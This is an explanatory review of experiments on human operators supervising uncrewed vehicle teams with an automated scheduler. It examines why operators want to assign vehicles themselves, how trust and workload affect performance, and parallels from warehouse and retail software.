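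Clare suggests that military personnel may lose trust faster when they see automation make mistakes, because they know how serious the consequences of a bad decision can be. Three of the five had received the treatment meant to raise trust before the missions, so the attempts to influence trust are not an obvious explanation. He also mentions a study with a different result, which tested planning tools for avoiding collisions at sea. Civilians seemed more open to such tools than military personnel in early interviews, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly after both had tried a prototype. It remains unclear whether military operators trust schedulers less than civilians do.

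### Did less trust mean less reliance?

Participants who trusted the scheduler more did not always rely on it more, that is, leave more decisions to it. Among those who rarely or never played games, the 15 with high initial trust and the four with low initial trust created search tasks and asked for new schedules at similar rates, and spent similar amounts of time examining the schedules. With four people in one group, only a very large difference would have been visible. Across all participants, those who played games more often reported somewhat higher trust and created slightly fewer search tasks, but both relationships were weak, and the second was only marginally significant.

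People may also rely on a scheduler because they have no time to do anything else. One participant wrote that it was easier to trust the scheduler when a lot was happening. Clare points out that this may have been reliance under heavy workload rather than an increase in trust.

Operators' behavior in the earlier experiments also offers some evidence. Clare and colleagues report that at least a third of the operators in the experiment before theirs ignored the prompts to consider a new schedule. This did not necessarily mean they distrusted the scheduler, because they could ask for a new schedule at any time. When the prompts came every 120 seconds, operators generally did not wait that long. Cummings and colleagues describe operators who ignored the prompts but replanned rapidly on their own, which means they were consulting the scheduler often, at times they chose.

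When participants later had the dial, they turned the prompts off at some point in only 10 of 87 sessions. Operators who had given up on the scheduler would have had little reason to leave its prompts on. This and the trust scores make it unlikely that participants generally rejected the scheduler. They wanted more say in how it worked, and many also wanted a say in the choice of vehicle.

### Did hidden variables cause the disagreements?

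Both theses suggest that participants' comments about wanting to assign vehicles "could be due to" the scheduler taking into account variables that the participants did not understand, such as a vehicle's fuel needs, speed or capabilities. This is plausible, because a need to refuel can make the best assignment look wrong on a map. But the explanation was suggested after the experiments, which were not designed to test it.

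A test would have needed to compare participants who could easily see why fuel or speed ruled out a vehicle with participants who could not, and neither the 2010 nor the 2013 experiment did so. The 2010 experiment varied how much control participants had over the scheduler's priorities and whether the rules of engagement changed during the mission. The 2013 experiment varied the attempts to influence trust, the height of the reference line and a delay in the performance graph.

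The settings of the simulator allow a partial check. Clare lists them for the 2010 experiment, in units that have meaning only inside the simulation:

| Vehicle | Cruising speed | Top speed | Fuel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 75 | 120 | 4 |
| Helicopter | 75 | 120 | 4 |
| Armed fixed-wing aircraft | 100 | 160 | 7 |
| Boat | 25 | 50 | 3 |

In the 2010 experiment, the helicopter and the unarmed fixed-wing aircraft had the same speed, fuel capacity and rate of fuel use. If a participant wanted to send one and the scheduler sent the other, the reason could have been how much fuel each had left, where it was or what else it had to do, but not a difference in those specifications. Speed could therefore explain only disputes that involved the boat or the armed aircraft.

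Fuel is a better candidate. All four vehicles burned fuel 2.5 times as fast at top speed as at cruising speed, but the aircraft flew only 1.6 times as fast, so an aircraft could fly only 64 percent as far on a full tank at top speed (1.6 ÷ 2.5). Two aircraft that had left base together could need to refuel at different times if one had been flying faster. At cruising speed, the armed aircraft could travel more than twice as far on a full tank as the helicopter, and the boat only a quarter as far. Someone who had learned the system in less than an hour could easily misjudge how far a vehicle could go before refueling.

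The vehicles' capabilities probably explain less. The boat had to stay on the water and only one aircraft was armed, and both facts would have been hard to overlook for long. A participant could still have forgotten one in a busy moment, but the comments Clare quotes do not describe such mistakes.

Several other explanations fit the comments at least as well. The scheduler may have made poor choices. The 2010 thesis attributes some of the frustration to "sub-optimal automation performance" in the sentence after the one about fuel and speed. In the 2013 thesis, Clare again calls the algorithm suboptimal when he explains why participants could not reach the high reference line. The vehicles that seemed idle while tasks went unassigned may have been following planned search paths, or the greedy algorithm may have wasted them. The comment is not detailed enough to tell which.

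Participants may also have understood the schedule but disagreed with its aims. The person in the earlier experiment who complained that the scheduler had other priorities disagreed with its goals, and more information about fuel would not have resolved that. In 2010, four of the ten participants who could select only one priority at a time complained about that restriction.

Another possibility is that some participants noticed a real fault in the scheduler. Three of the 20 who could adjust the priorities wrote that it seemed to favor some selected priorities over others, although they had been told that all of them counted equally. Clare thought the scheduler's performance or design might be responsible and recommended further research.

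When the scheduler refused a task in a "what if" query, the screen did not explain why, which could make all of these problems worse. An operator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it was a sound decision or a mistake. Participants suggested better feedback, and Clare expected that giving the reason would reduce frustration.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording each disagreement as it happens. They would ask the operator which vehicle should have gone and why, then rerun the scheduler without the fuel limits. If the new schedule used the operator's vehicle, the fuel limits would explain the disagreement, as in the two-aircraft example. If a slower, more thorough search found a better schedule under the original limits, the algorithm had produced a poor one. If neither happened, the operator might have had different priorities or misread the map. This analysis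 is not possible with the comments from 2010 and 2013, because they came after the missions and rarely identify a particular assignment.

Hidden variables therefore probably account for some of the disagreements, with fuel the most likely. The experiments don't show how many disagreements they explain, so it would be wrong to treat the 53 percent or the 35 percent as the share of operators who misunderstood a good schedule.

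### Complaints outside OPS-USERS

According to Clare, operators who used other planning software in a 2004 study by Hanson and coworkers also wanted to better understand why the algorithm made particular recommendations. The researchers thought that operators would trust the automation more if they could communicate their goals to it.

Clare lists similar complaints about opaque plans in the work of Howe and coworkers on satellite scheduling and in a 2007 MIT thesis by Marquez on planning routes across the moon. These systems had different tasks and time pressures, so OPS-USERS is not the only system whose automated plans are hard to understand. Clare's summaries of these studies mention requests for reasons, but give no count of people who wanted to choose the vehicle themselves.

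## What other reasons do people have for wanting to decide themselves?

An operator can fully understand a schedule, including how it accounts for each vehicle's fuel and speed, and still want to choose the vehicle herself. She may have information that is not in the software, or a tactical plan that she cannot express in it. She may also like making the decision, or have to explain the result afterward.

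Most of the evidence on these reasons comes from warehouses, shops and laboratory tasks in which people accept or reject a computed answer, and little comes from vehicle teams. These situations vary in how closely they resemble an operator's.

### Information that is not in the software

According to Clare and colleagues, users of the satellite scheduler by Howe and coworkers could change a recommended plan to correct mistakes or fit in an emergency request. Such a request is a simple case of private information. Someone calls the operator, and the software's plan doesn't account for the request until she enters it.

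Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005) point out that users of optimization software may know constraints and preferences that it leaves out, and that experienced users may also have a sense of where to look for good solutions.

An operator who knows that a camera is broken mainly needs a way to report it, so that the scheduler can pick another vehicle without her help. A sense of which schedules are good is harder to report. In the idle boat example, the software already had all the facts, but the algorithm still missed the best schedule. An operator who saw that the boat should visit the coastal site could express this only by assigning it there, which is why vehicle-level control suits this kind of knowledge.

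Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers at the Alibaba Group, a Chinese e-commerce company. An algorithm told the packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to make good use of the space. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and these departures slowed packing.

Sun and colleagues attribute the departures to two causes. Sometimes the packers had more information than the algorithm and found a better solution. At other times they disliked the instructions, could not follow them exactly or chose not to. The second cause should matter less for vehicle teams, because the vehicles carry out the schedule. But the operator still has to keep track of the schedule, so she may prefer a simpler one.

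The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict which packages a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a field experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version, switching fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent of the targeted packages, and the average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 percent. About four-fifths of the switching remained, so predicting workers' choices was only a partial substitute for letting them decide.

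A vehicle scheduler could learn from overrides in a similar way. If operators kept recalling the same aircraft from the coast, the scheduler could stop sending it there. But it would also learn operators' mistakes, such as repeatedly misjudging the helicopter's fuel.

Retail managers also override software for a mixture of good and bad reasons. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a research summary, reports that managers at one large retailer improved forecasts by overriding a predictive model when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. By analogy, an operator's judgment should be most useful with a new type of vehicle or in an unfamiliar area, where the designers had little information.

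*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) gives a less favorable picture. Store managers in the study received automatic advice on when to order stock and how much, but they delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. The study presents behavioral biases as a possible reason. But a manager who knew about a local festival would also order early, so the timing of an order can't by itself show whether the manager was biased or well informed.

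The closest recent parallel to assigning vehicles is at Amazon, where software recommends which warehouse workers should go to which area. In July 2026, El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* described a conflict over this software, based on internal documents and conversations that Business Insider had reviewed. Some managers asked engineers to turn the system off. They complained that it withdrew staff after a brief dip in packages, even though work might pick up again minutes later. Others said it moved people out of critical areas or left them without tasks while different systems synchronized.

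One manager asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavily built worker was much better at chasing packages than a small 67-year-old colleague. This is similar to the example of the aircraft with an unreliable camera. The manager knew something about an individual that the software ignored, and the obvious way to use that knowledge was to choose who did the job.

These complaints show what managers thought they knew, but not whether they were right. El HuffPost also quotes an internal Amazon document which argues that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless the algorithm is in control. The difficulty is real because if a manager adds three people and the shift goes well, nobody knows whether the original number would have been enough. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the technology at only a few U.S. sites and that managers still made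 the final staffing decisions.

If private information is the main reason operators ask to choose a vehicle, they should be able to name the fact behind each request. Giving them a way to report those facts should make many of the requests unnecessary. Requests should also be more common when the software's description of the mission is poor.

The participants in the MIT experiments had no such knowledge about individual vehicles, and they could enter most of the intelligence they received about targets by changing a target's identification or priority. Private information therefore does little to explain the comments that Clare collected, though it is a strong reason for vehicle-level control in real operations.

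### Tactical plans and numerical settings

An operator may also know exactly what she wants but find that the software has no setting for it. The operators in the 2004 study by Hanson and coworkers, who thought more in tactics than in numbers, had a similar problem. The researchers argued that letting operators communicate tactical objectives to the algorithm would also produce plans closer to what they wanted.

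Suppose an operator wants to keep a hostile tank from escaping across a bridge. She wants one aircraft to watch the bridge and another to follow the tank, and neither should leave to refuel until a replacement has arrived. In OPS-USERS she would have to break this plan into a search task near the bridge, a high priority for the tank and perhaps a loiter task for the armed aircraft. These commands don't specify that the tasks belong together, so the scheduler could fit in the search, skip the tracking and still report a good score.

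An operator whose plan keeps failing in this way may well ask to assign the vehicles herself. But she doesn't necessarily care which aircraft watches the bridge. A command such as "keep the bridge under observation until relieved" might satisfy her completely and let the scheduler choose the vehicle. Hanson's findings therefore support a better language for stating goals as much as they support vehicle-level control.

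Miller and coworkers tried to provide such a language with a system called Playbook. According to Clare and colleagues, the designers grouped common tasks for uncrewed vehicles into "plays", and the operator picked a play from a set of templates. Playbook worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues thought it might be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because the operator could choose only from plays prepared in advance.

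The same limit applies to any fixed list of goals. Orders to individual vehicles are slow to give, but an operator can combine them into a plan that no designer foresaw. Even when the goal-level commands are good, vehicle-level control is therefore a useful fallback for when no goal on the list matches what she has in mind.

In a small experiment by Forest and coworkers, the six participants gave their highest rating to the interface that offered the most control over the objective function, which complicates the idea that people don't think in numbers. They found it intuitive to adjust the weights and had more trust in the resulting plans. However, they were planning before a mission. Each search by the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole process could take up to 15 minutes, so they had time to try a weight, look at the plan and try again. An operator following a moving target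 doesn't have that time and has to know in advance which number will produce the behavior she wants.

Personal preferences are also difficult to express as settings. Zheng et al. (2023) make this point about astronauts who plan their own working days. They argue that a fully automated schedule obscures preferences, which differ between people and may change during a mission, and that crew members may feel they are following it blindly. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies more strongly to astronauts, who must live by the schedule, than to someone who supervises machines.

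If missing goals are the main reason, an operator should have no preference between vehicles that serve her purpose equally well. The operator who wanted a helicopter in the southeastern corner would accept the fixed-wing aircraft if it arrived in time. Operators would also tend to make requests that involve several vehicles, because tactical plans often depend on how vehicles work together. Of the comments from the MIT experiments, the complaint that the scheduler had different priorities fits this explanation best.

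### Wanting some control for its own sake

People may also want to decide even when their decisions are no better than the system's. Psychologists call a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs better than a person "algorithm aversion". In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to stake their earnings on either an algorithm or a human forecaster. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

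The decline in trust in the 2013 MIT experiment looks similar, but the experiment had no human scheduler for comparison. Participants might have lost just as much trust in a person who sent what looked like the wrong aircraft across the map. They also had a harder time recognizing mistakes than people who can check a forecast against the outcome, because an operator rarely finds out how the mission would have gone with another assignment.

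In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers looked for ways to make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Participants forecast how well students had done on a standardized test and could use their own forecasts or rely on a statistical model. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts. They performed better as a result, because the model was more accurate than they were.

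Participants who could move a forecast by up to ten percentile points were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by only two. Dietvorst and his coauthors concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly want more. If the same is true of vehicle operators, a designer could let them make a few assignments in each mission, leave the rest to the scheduler and expect most of their demand to assign tasks themselves to disappear.

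But the MIT participants already had some control, and many still asked to assign vehicles, possibly because their search tasks and "what if" queries did not always have a visible effect. In the forecasting experiments, a change of two points always took effect. A small amount of control may satisfy people only if it works every time.

People will sometimes give up money to keep control of a decision, as Owens, Grossman and Fackler found in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants chose whether to bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Based on those estimates, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions if only money mattered, but they did so in 64.9 percent. On average they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

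Overconfidence does not explain the result, because the calculation used the participants' own beliefs about who would answer correctly. Bartling, Fehr and Herz reached a similar conclusion in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Most of their participants valued the right to make a decision at more than it could earn them.

In the two-aircraft example, the scheduler's plan was worth 86.9 points. An operator willing to give up 8 percent of that to keep control would accept a plan of her own worth 79.9 points, and one willing to give up 15 percent would accept 73.9. The operator's preferred plan, which sent aircraft A to T1 and B to T2, was worth only 67.7, a loss of 22 percent. If she knew how much worse her plan was, a typical control premium would not be enough to make her insist on it, but it would easily be enough for her to reject a schedule only 1 percent better than her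 own.

This calculation is only illustrative. Points in a simulated mission are not money, and participants in the betting experiment chose between themselves and another person. They also answered the quiz questions themselves, whereas an operator who picks the helicopter still leaves the flying to software, so she might value that choice less than a bet on her own knowledge.

If operators value control in itself, giving them better information and better goal-level commands should only partly reduce their wish to assign tasks themselves. Some would want to confirm or change assignments even when they agreed with the schedule. This wish should also grow after a visible mistake and weaken when each decision takes more effort or loses them more points.

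### Having to answer for the result

Operators of real vehicles answer to supervisors when an aircraft crashes or a target is lost, so it seems natural that they want to make the decisions themselves. The experimental evidence supports a narrower claim, that accountability makes people check automation more carefully.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to miss a problem because an automated aid did not report it, or to follow the aid when better information contradicts it. An accountable operator should therefore be more likely to notice a bad assignment and want to change it. But the participants were not choosing how much authority to keep, so the experiment does not show that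 accountability makes people want to assign tasks themselves.

BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, also based on Business Insider's reporting, notes that managers distrusted the software's recommendations particularly when these seemed to leave their own area short of staff and threaten its productivity. Many looked for loopholes that let them add staff hours. A recommendation to move three people could help the warehouse as a whole even if the manager was right that it would hurt one area.

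According to the summary of the retail study, managers' overrides could make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured the managers or when the managers' incentives did not match the company's. Responsibility for a result can therefore give a person a reason to override, even if it gives no reason to expect a better outcome.

An operator of a vehicle team might face the same conflict if she were responsible for one vehicle type or one part of the map. If her commander judged her by how well she covered the southeast, for example, she would want to keep the helicopter there even if the team needed it more elsewhere. Neither a fuel display nor a better explanation would change her mind, because she could understand the schedule perfectly and still want the helicopter in her area. The remedy would be to judge her by the result of the whole mission.

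Accountability could also push an operator toward accepting the schedule. If the mission goes badly, she can point to the software if she followed it, but overriding it makes the decision visibly hers. Which choice is safer for her depends on the organization. BloombergQuint reported that in the spring of 2019, Amazon executives told the managers of one warehouse to rely on the recommendations of a staffing program called AutoFlow. The managers could step in if they saw something go wrong, but the general message was to let the software make mistakes so that its developers could learn from them.

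Such an instruction largely takes the blame for a bad recommendation off the managers, but not all of them were comfortable with the software. The head of the warehouse's shipping department said his team would have done better than the program and that this was hard to accept. His discomfort is hard to explain as fear of blame. He may have had better information, or he may have disliked giving up control.

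Participants in the MIT experiments had little reason to fear blame. They knew which measures the researchers would use to judge their performance, but no one's job or safety depended on the result. They already made the decision with the most serious consequences, which was whether to launch a weapon. The comments that Clare quotes are about search tasks and vehicle paths, where one would expect less fear of blame than in weapon launches.

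Pressure to perform may still have mattered. If the high reference line in the 2013 experiment made people want control as well as frustrating them, more people in the high-line group than in the low-line group should have asked to assign vehicles. A simple comparison of the original comments would test this, although groups of this size could reveal only a large difference.

### When people prefer to leave the assignments to a machine

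Some people who have tried both arrangements prefer not to decide. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which teams of people and robots divided up an assembly job. A participant assigned all the tasks, shared the assignments with a robot or left them to the robot, depending on the condition. The robot was better at allocating the work, and participants preferred to give it that authority.

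Gombolay's participants had a chance to allocate the tasks themselves and found that they preferred being on an efficient team. This is a serious objection to the idea that everyone wants to stay in control. The MIT participants who asked for vehicle-level control had never tried it in that simulator, and some might have changed their minds after trying it briefly.

Two differences between the situations could explain the different preferences. The people in Gombolay's experiments did part of the assembly work themselves, so allocating tasks was an extra chore, whereas an operator of uncrewed vehicles has no job other than supervising the team. Laboratory assembly tasks also tend to have a clear finish, so a team can see when it has worked faster. In OPS-USERS, a participant who saw an aircraft fly the wrong way had little evidence that the schedule was saving time.

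Gombolay and colleagues also found, in an unplanned analysis, that people working with a robot tended to give themselves a disproportionate share of the work. An operator who supervises vehicles can't take on a search task herself, but she could favor the vehicles she is watching most closely, which would also divide the work unevenly.

The results suggest that the wish for control depends on how well the automation visibly performs and how much work the alternative involves. They do not contradict the control premium, which averaged 8 to 15 percent. If assigning tasks by hand lowers the team's performance by more than that, many people should be willing to give up control.

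### What would tell the reasons apart

An operator's reaction is most informative after she has objected to an assignment and the scheduler has responded. An experiment could let her name the vehicle she wants, then let her report a fact the software lacks or state a purpose in ordinary language. The scheduler would use this information to propose another plan, and the researchers would record whether she still wanted to choose the vehicle herself.

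If an operator no longer wants to choose the vehicle after reporting the broken camera, she wanted to choose because she knew something the software didn't. If she accepts any vehicle once the software takes into account that the bridge must stay under observation, she needed a better way to express her goal. Sometimes the new plan will include exactly the vehicle she asked for. If she still wants to make the assignment herself, doing so won't improve the mission, so she either values making the decision or feels responsible for it.

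To separate those two reasons, the researchers could vary who has to explain the result. Some operators would have to justify the mission to an expert afterward, while others would learn that the scheduler's designers would do so. If the demand to decide was much weaker in the second group, accountability probably caused it. If it was equally strong in both groups, the operators probably wanted the decision for its own sake.

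Operators may claim to know something when they only have a hunch, so the experiment should also check their reasons. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a suitable method in a field experiment on the pricing of 32,000 products in 12 countries. People proposed price changes, and the researchers blocked some of them to compare the results with and without the changes. To limit the risk to the business, they blocked only changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly.

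In a simulator no business is at risk, so researchers could carry out a random half of the overrides operators request. They would have to judge the results by what happened in the simulated world, since the scheduler's own score would not account for the broken camera. Overrides based on real knowledge should then do better than the original assignments, and those operators wanted only so that they could decide should not.

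## Does assigning vehicles directly produce better results?

An experiment published in 2014 compared controlling individual vehicles with writing a list of tasks that the vehicles divided among themselves. Operators performed significantly better overall with the task list, and their performance also held up better when the workload increased. Experience with video games helped, but a small amount was enough.

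The researchers suggested that future work aim for a flexible system in which operators concentrate on a main goal but can still take vehicle-level control when they need it, without a loss in performance.

Operators in the vehicle-level version had to make every assignment, including the many they would have been happy to leave to software. The MIT participants who wanted to choose a vehicle wanted to do so only "at times". The result is therefore good evidence against replacing the scheduler with manual assignment, but only indirect evidence about a scheduler that lets operators make a few exceptions.

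### How vehicles end up waiting for the operator

Under vehicle-level control, each vehicle needs a new decision from the operator whenever it finishes its work. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* treats the operator's job as a flow of tasks through a system. If two vehicles need a decision at the same time, one has to wait.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a vehicle works on its own for 100 seconds on average and then needs a decision that takes the operator 20 seconds. Both times vary randomly (they follow an exponential distribution), and she deals with one vehicle at a time. Standard queueing theory then gives these averages:

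| Vehicles | Time the operator is busy | Wait before each decision | Vehicles at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 3 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 13 seconds | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 seconds | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 52 seconds | 4.6 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 121 seconds | 5.0 |

Going from two vehicles to four nearly doubles the average number at work, but going from eight to twelve adds less than half a vehicle because the extra ones mostly wait for the operator. Each decision takes her 20 seconds and gives a vehicle 100 seconds of work, so the average can never exceed five. With a fifth vehicle, she is also busy more than 70 percent of the time, a level beyond which performance can drop markedly.

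An operator could keep more vehicles working by assigning each one several tasks in a single decision. If a decision took 40 seconds but kept a vehicle busy for 300, she could keep up to 7.5 vehicles working. But longer plans go out of date when targets move, and she would have to interrupt the vehicles to change their plans.

Under goal-level control, the operator's work depends more on events in the mission than on the size of the team. If a new target or schedule takes 20 seconds of her time once a minute, she is busy a third of the time whether she has four vehicles or twelve. In practice, a larger team finds more targets for her to identify, so her work still grows, but no vehicle has to wait for her to tell it where to go next. This would explain why the task list held up better under a higher workload in the 2014 experiment.

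Under goal-level control, some tasks still have to wait for the operator. In OPS-USERS, a new tracking or attack task could not start until the operator approved a schedule that included it. The vehicles searched in the meantime, so a slow operator delayed those tasks but did not leave the vehicles idle.

The number of vehicles one person can handle is not fixed. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of earlier studies on aerial and ground vehicles, in response to a U.S. defense roadmap that called for research on when a single pilot should be allowed to control several aircraft. Published estimates range from four or five vehicles to as many as twelve if the automation is good enough that the operator only has to supervise. The table shows why the estimates vary so much. If each decision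 took 10 seconds instead of 20, the maximum number of vehicles would double.

The limit can also be much lower. *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance* describes a later experiment in which 16 operators carried out search tasks with one or two aircraft and one or two ground vehicles. With more vehicles, the tasks took longer and the operators' mental workload rose, even though nobody had more than four. The experiment varied the number of vehicles, not the kind of control, so it supports the explanation for the 2014 result but does not replicate the result.

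### What the 50 percent improvement measured

Evidence from OPS-USERS suggests that operators do better making some of the decisions than none, even if they do worse when they make all the assignments. In their 2011 article, Cummings and colleagues report that human guidance improved the system's performance, measured as the share of available targets the team found, by up to 50 percent.

The comparison was with a "perfectly obedient operator", one person who flew 27 missions, opened the schedule comparison screen at every prompt and accepted every proposed schedule, usually within half a second. This person never created a search task or changed a plan, so the results show roughly what the automation could do when the human only approved its schedules.

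The guided missions came only from the nine participants who replanned when prompted, and these nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. The researchers identified them after the experiment with a statistical method that groups people by similar behavior. So the comparison was between the automation and the participants who used it most successfully, and the 50 percent is the largest difference these nine achieved, not what a typical participant added.

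The benefit also varied with the task and with the time between prompts:

| Measure | Guided missions compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Area covered | Up to 30% better with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
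| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference (p = 0.974) |

With prompts every 120 seconds, the guided teams found more targets than the obedient team, although they covered no more ground. Cummings and colleagues conclude that participants were better at judging when the team should return to an area and where it had not yet searched. Returning to an area doesn't increase the ground covered, but a moving target may have arrived there since the last search.

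The obedient operator's coverage improved steadily as the prompts became less frequent, probably because the vehicles searched only in their spare time. Every approved schedule gave them new tracking and attack tasks, which left less time for searching. The researchers had fixed the intervals to control the experiment, and they acknowledge that a real system would probably not produce plans so regularly. Part of the 30 percent gain in coverage may therefore come from participants compensating for an unfavorable setting.

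Tracking left little room for improvement, because the automation kept track of found targets between 79 and 99 percent of the time. Tracking also required calculations that a person could not do quickly enough. Participants could help only indirectly, by searching for targets the team had lost. Attacks followed simple rules, and the armed aircraft was in the right place without the participants' help.

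The nine participants created search tasks and changed about 30 percent of the proposed schedules, but none of them assigned a vehicle. The experiment shows that people can contribute a lot through goal-level control, at least in searching. It can't show how much each intervention contributed, because the obedient operator neither created search tasks nor changed schedules.

### What a typical operator added

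Clare's 2013 experiment gives a better idea of the average benefit because it includes all 48 participants. An obedient operator covered 56.2 percent of the area in that version of the simulator. The participants covered 63.0 percent on average, 12 percent more than the obedient operator, and the best mission covered 85.0 percent, 51 percent more.

In 16 of the 96 missions, the participant covered less area than the obedient operator, so about one mission in six might have gone better by this measure if the person had approved everything. Covering the area was not the only goal, and some of these participants may have given up coverage to follow targets more closely. But an operator can hinder a mission even without controlling individual vehicles.

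Clare also compared the 17 missions with the highest coverage, which averaged 75.6 percent, with the 15 lowest, which averaged 49.6 percent. Participants in the high-coverage missions started with moderate trust in the scheduler and kept it. In the low-coverage missions, trust started higher and fell to about the same level by the end. Clare thinks the low performers recognized the scheduler's weaknesses too late to recover. They may also have lost trust because their missions were going badly.

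### Operators who ignored the prompts

Operators can also do harm by intervening too often. Cummings and colleagues examined this in their 2010 article on replanning. It analyzes the same experiment that produced the 50 percent result, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence. Each participant flew three sessions, one with prompts every 30 seconds, one with prompts every 45 seconds and one with prompts every 120 seconds.

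Rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Participants who did poorly tended to ignore the prompts and replan rapidly at times of their own choosing, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

The nine successful participants, whom the researchers called "consenters", accepted the timing of the prompts but changed nearly a third of the plans, so the name overstates their compliance. Because they followed the prompts, they didn't have to keep deciding whether it was time for a new schedule and could use their attention to judge the schedule itself.

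This does not prove that ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, because the participants chose how to respond. The consenters also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes toward uncrewed aircraft, and participants who disliked the aircraft might have ignored the prompts and made less effort in other ways. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some participants to follow the prompts and others to choose their own times.

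The findings about gaming are also somewhat inconsistent. In this experiment, gamers cooperated more with the automation and performed better. In Clare's 2013 experiment, gaming was unrelated to the area covered (correlation 0.008), although frequent gamers were somewhat better at keeping track of targets and needed less time to operate the interface.

The study still gives reason for caution about vehicle-level control. An operator who keeps correcting assignments would create the same kind of extra work as one who keeps requesting new schedules. If the scheduler had to rearrange the other vehicles after each correction, the operator would then have new assignments to check.

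### Can a little distrust help?

Clare's experiment also tested whether operators perform better if they trust the scheduler less at the start. He had built a computer simulation of how trust, workload and intervention influence each other during a mission. Because the OPS-USERS algorithm did not always find the best schedule, the simulation predicted that operators with less trust would intervene more often and cover more area. It predicted 68.6 percent coverage for operators with lowered trust, 62.7 percent for those with unchanged trust and 60.3 percent for those with raised trust.

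To change the participants' trust, Clare used priming, exposing people to information that influences their later judgments. After training, 16 participants read six favorable comments by earlier users, who called the scheduler fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six unfavorable comments by users who complained that it made poor decisions. The remaining 16 read no comments. During the missions, participants rated their trust every two minutes.

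A third of the participants in the 2013 experiment had read the unfavorable comments, which included earlier users' wish to assign tasks by hand, before they wrote their own. Some of the 17 who asked for vehicle-level control may therefore have been repeating what they had read, which weakens the experiment's evidence about how many operators ask for it. The 2010 figure of 53 percent does not have this problem.

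Across all 48 participants, the three groups covered almost exactly the same area (p = 0.984). The favorable comments raised trust, and participants who had read them gave trust ratings during the missions that were 24 percent higher than those from participants who had read the unfavorable comments. But the unfavorable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with reading no comments. The experiment is therefore a better test of the effects of trusting a scheduler too much than of distrusting it.

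Clare then looked separately at the 18 frequent players of computer or video games. The six who had read the favorable comments had 35 percent higher trust during the missions than the five who had read the unfavorable ones, but they covered less of the area (59.6 percent compared with 66.0 percent). The difference in coverage was marginally significant (p = 0.086).

The behavior of these two groups fits the explanation from the simulation. The frequent players who had read unfavorable comments asked for new schedules more often and created more search tasks, without being busier overall. High performers in an earlier experiment with OPS-USERS had behaved similarly. Among the 30 participants who played less often, the comments changed their reported trust but not their behavior.

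Clare suggests that frequent players tend to trust automation too much at first, and that the unfavorable comments corrected this. He adds that the comments may also have reminded them of what they had learned from games, where players often have to manipulate automated characters to get the result they want.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Clare divided the participants by gaming habits after noticing that frequent players were unevenly distributed between two other conditions, and unplanned subgroup comparisons are more likely to produce differences by chance. The analysis also made the sample look larger than it was by treating each person's two missions as separate observations, so 11 people became 22 data points.

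A standard t-test, calculated roughly from the reported averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.10 if each person's two missions were completely independent. The p-value rises to about 0.26 if the missions were so similar that the second added no information. The true value is probably in between, which is too high to conclude that the comments affected coverage even for frequent players.

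Participants who had read the unfavorable comments were also more likely to destroy a target by mistake. This happened in 14 of the 96 missions, either because the target was friendly or because the rules did not yet allow an attack. Participants who had read the unfavorable comments flew 11 of those 14 missions. They made such a mistake in 34 percent of their missions, compared with 5 percent for the other two groups combined. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each person's two missions count as one.

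Clare's preferred explanation is that these participants had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules. They took 61 percent longer than the favorable group to answer one chat question and 46 percent longer to answer another, but three other measures of spare attention showed no difference. He also mentions frustration and low expectations as possible causes. A few more percentage points of searched area would not justify destroying a friendly vehicle.

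Some distrust may still be useful if it concerns a specific weakness in the software. An operator who knows that the scheduler neglects distant corners can check those corners and leave the tracking to the software. If she is told only that the software makes poor decisions, she won't know what to check and may focus on parts of the mission that were going well.

### How many overrides can an operator afford?

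The results so far suggest treating an operator's attention as a limited amount of time. The nine successful participants in the 2011 article were busy 44 percent of the time, which left 156 seconds in a ten-minute session before they reached the 70 percent mark. If choosing a vehicle takes 20 seconds, as in the queueing example, they could have made about seven choices without becoming overloaded. Assigning all the work of four vehicles would have taken about 18 choices, or 60 percent of their time.

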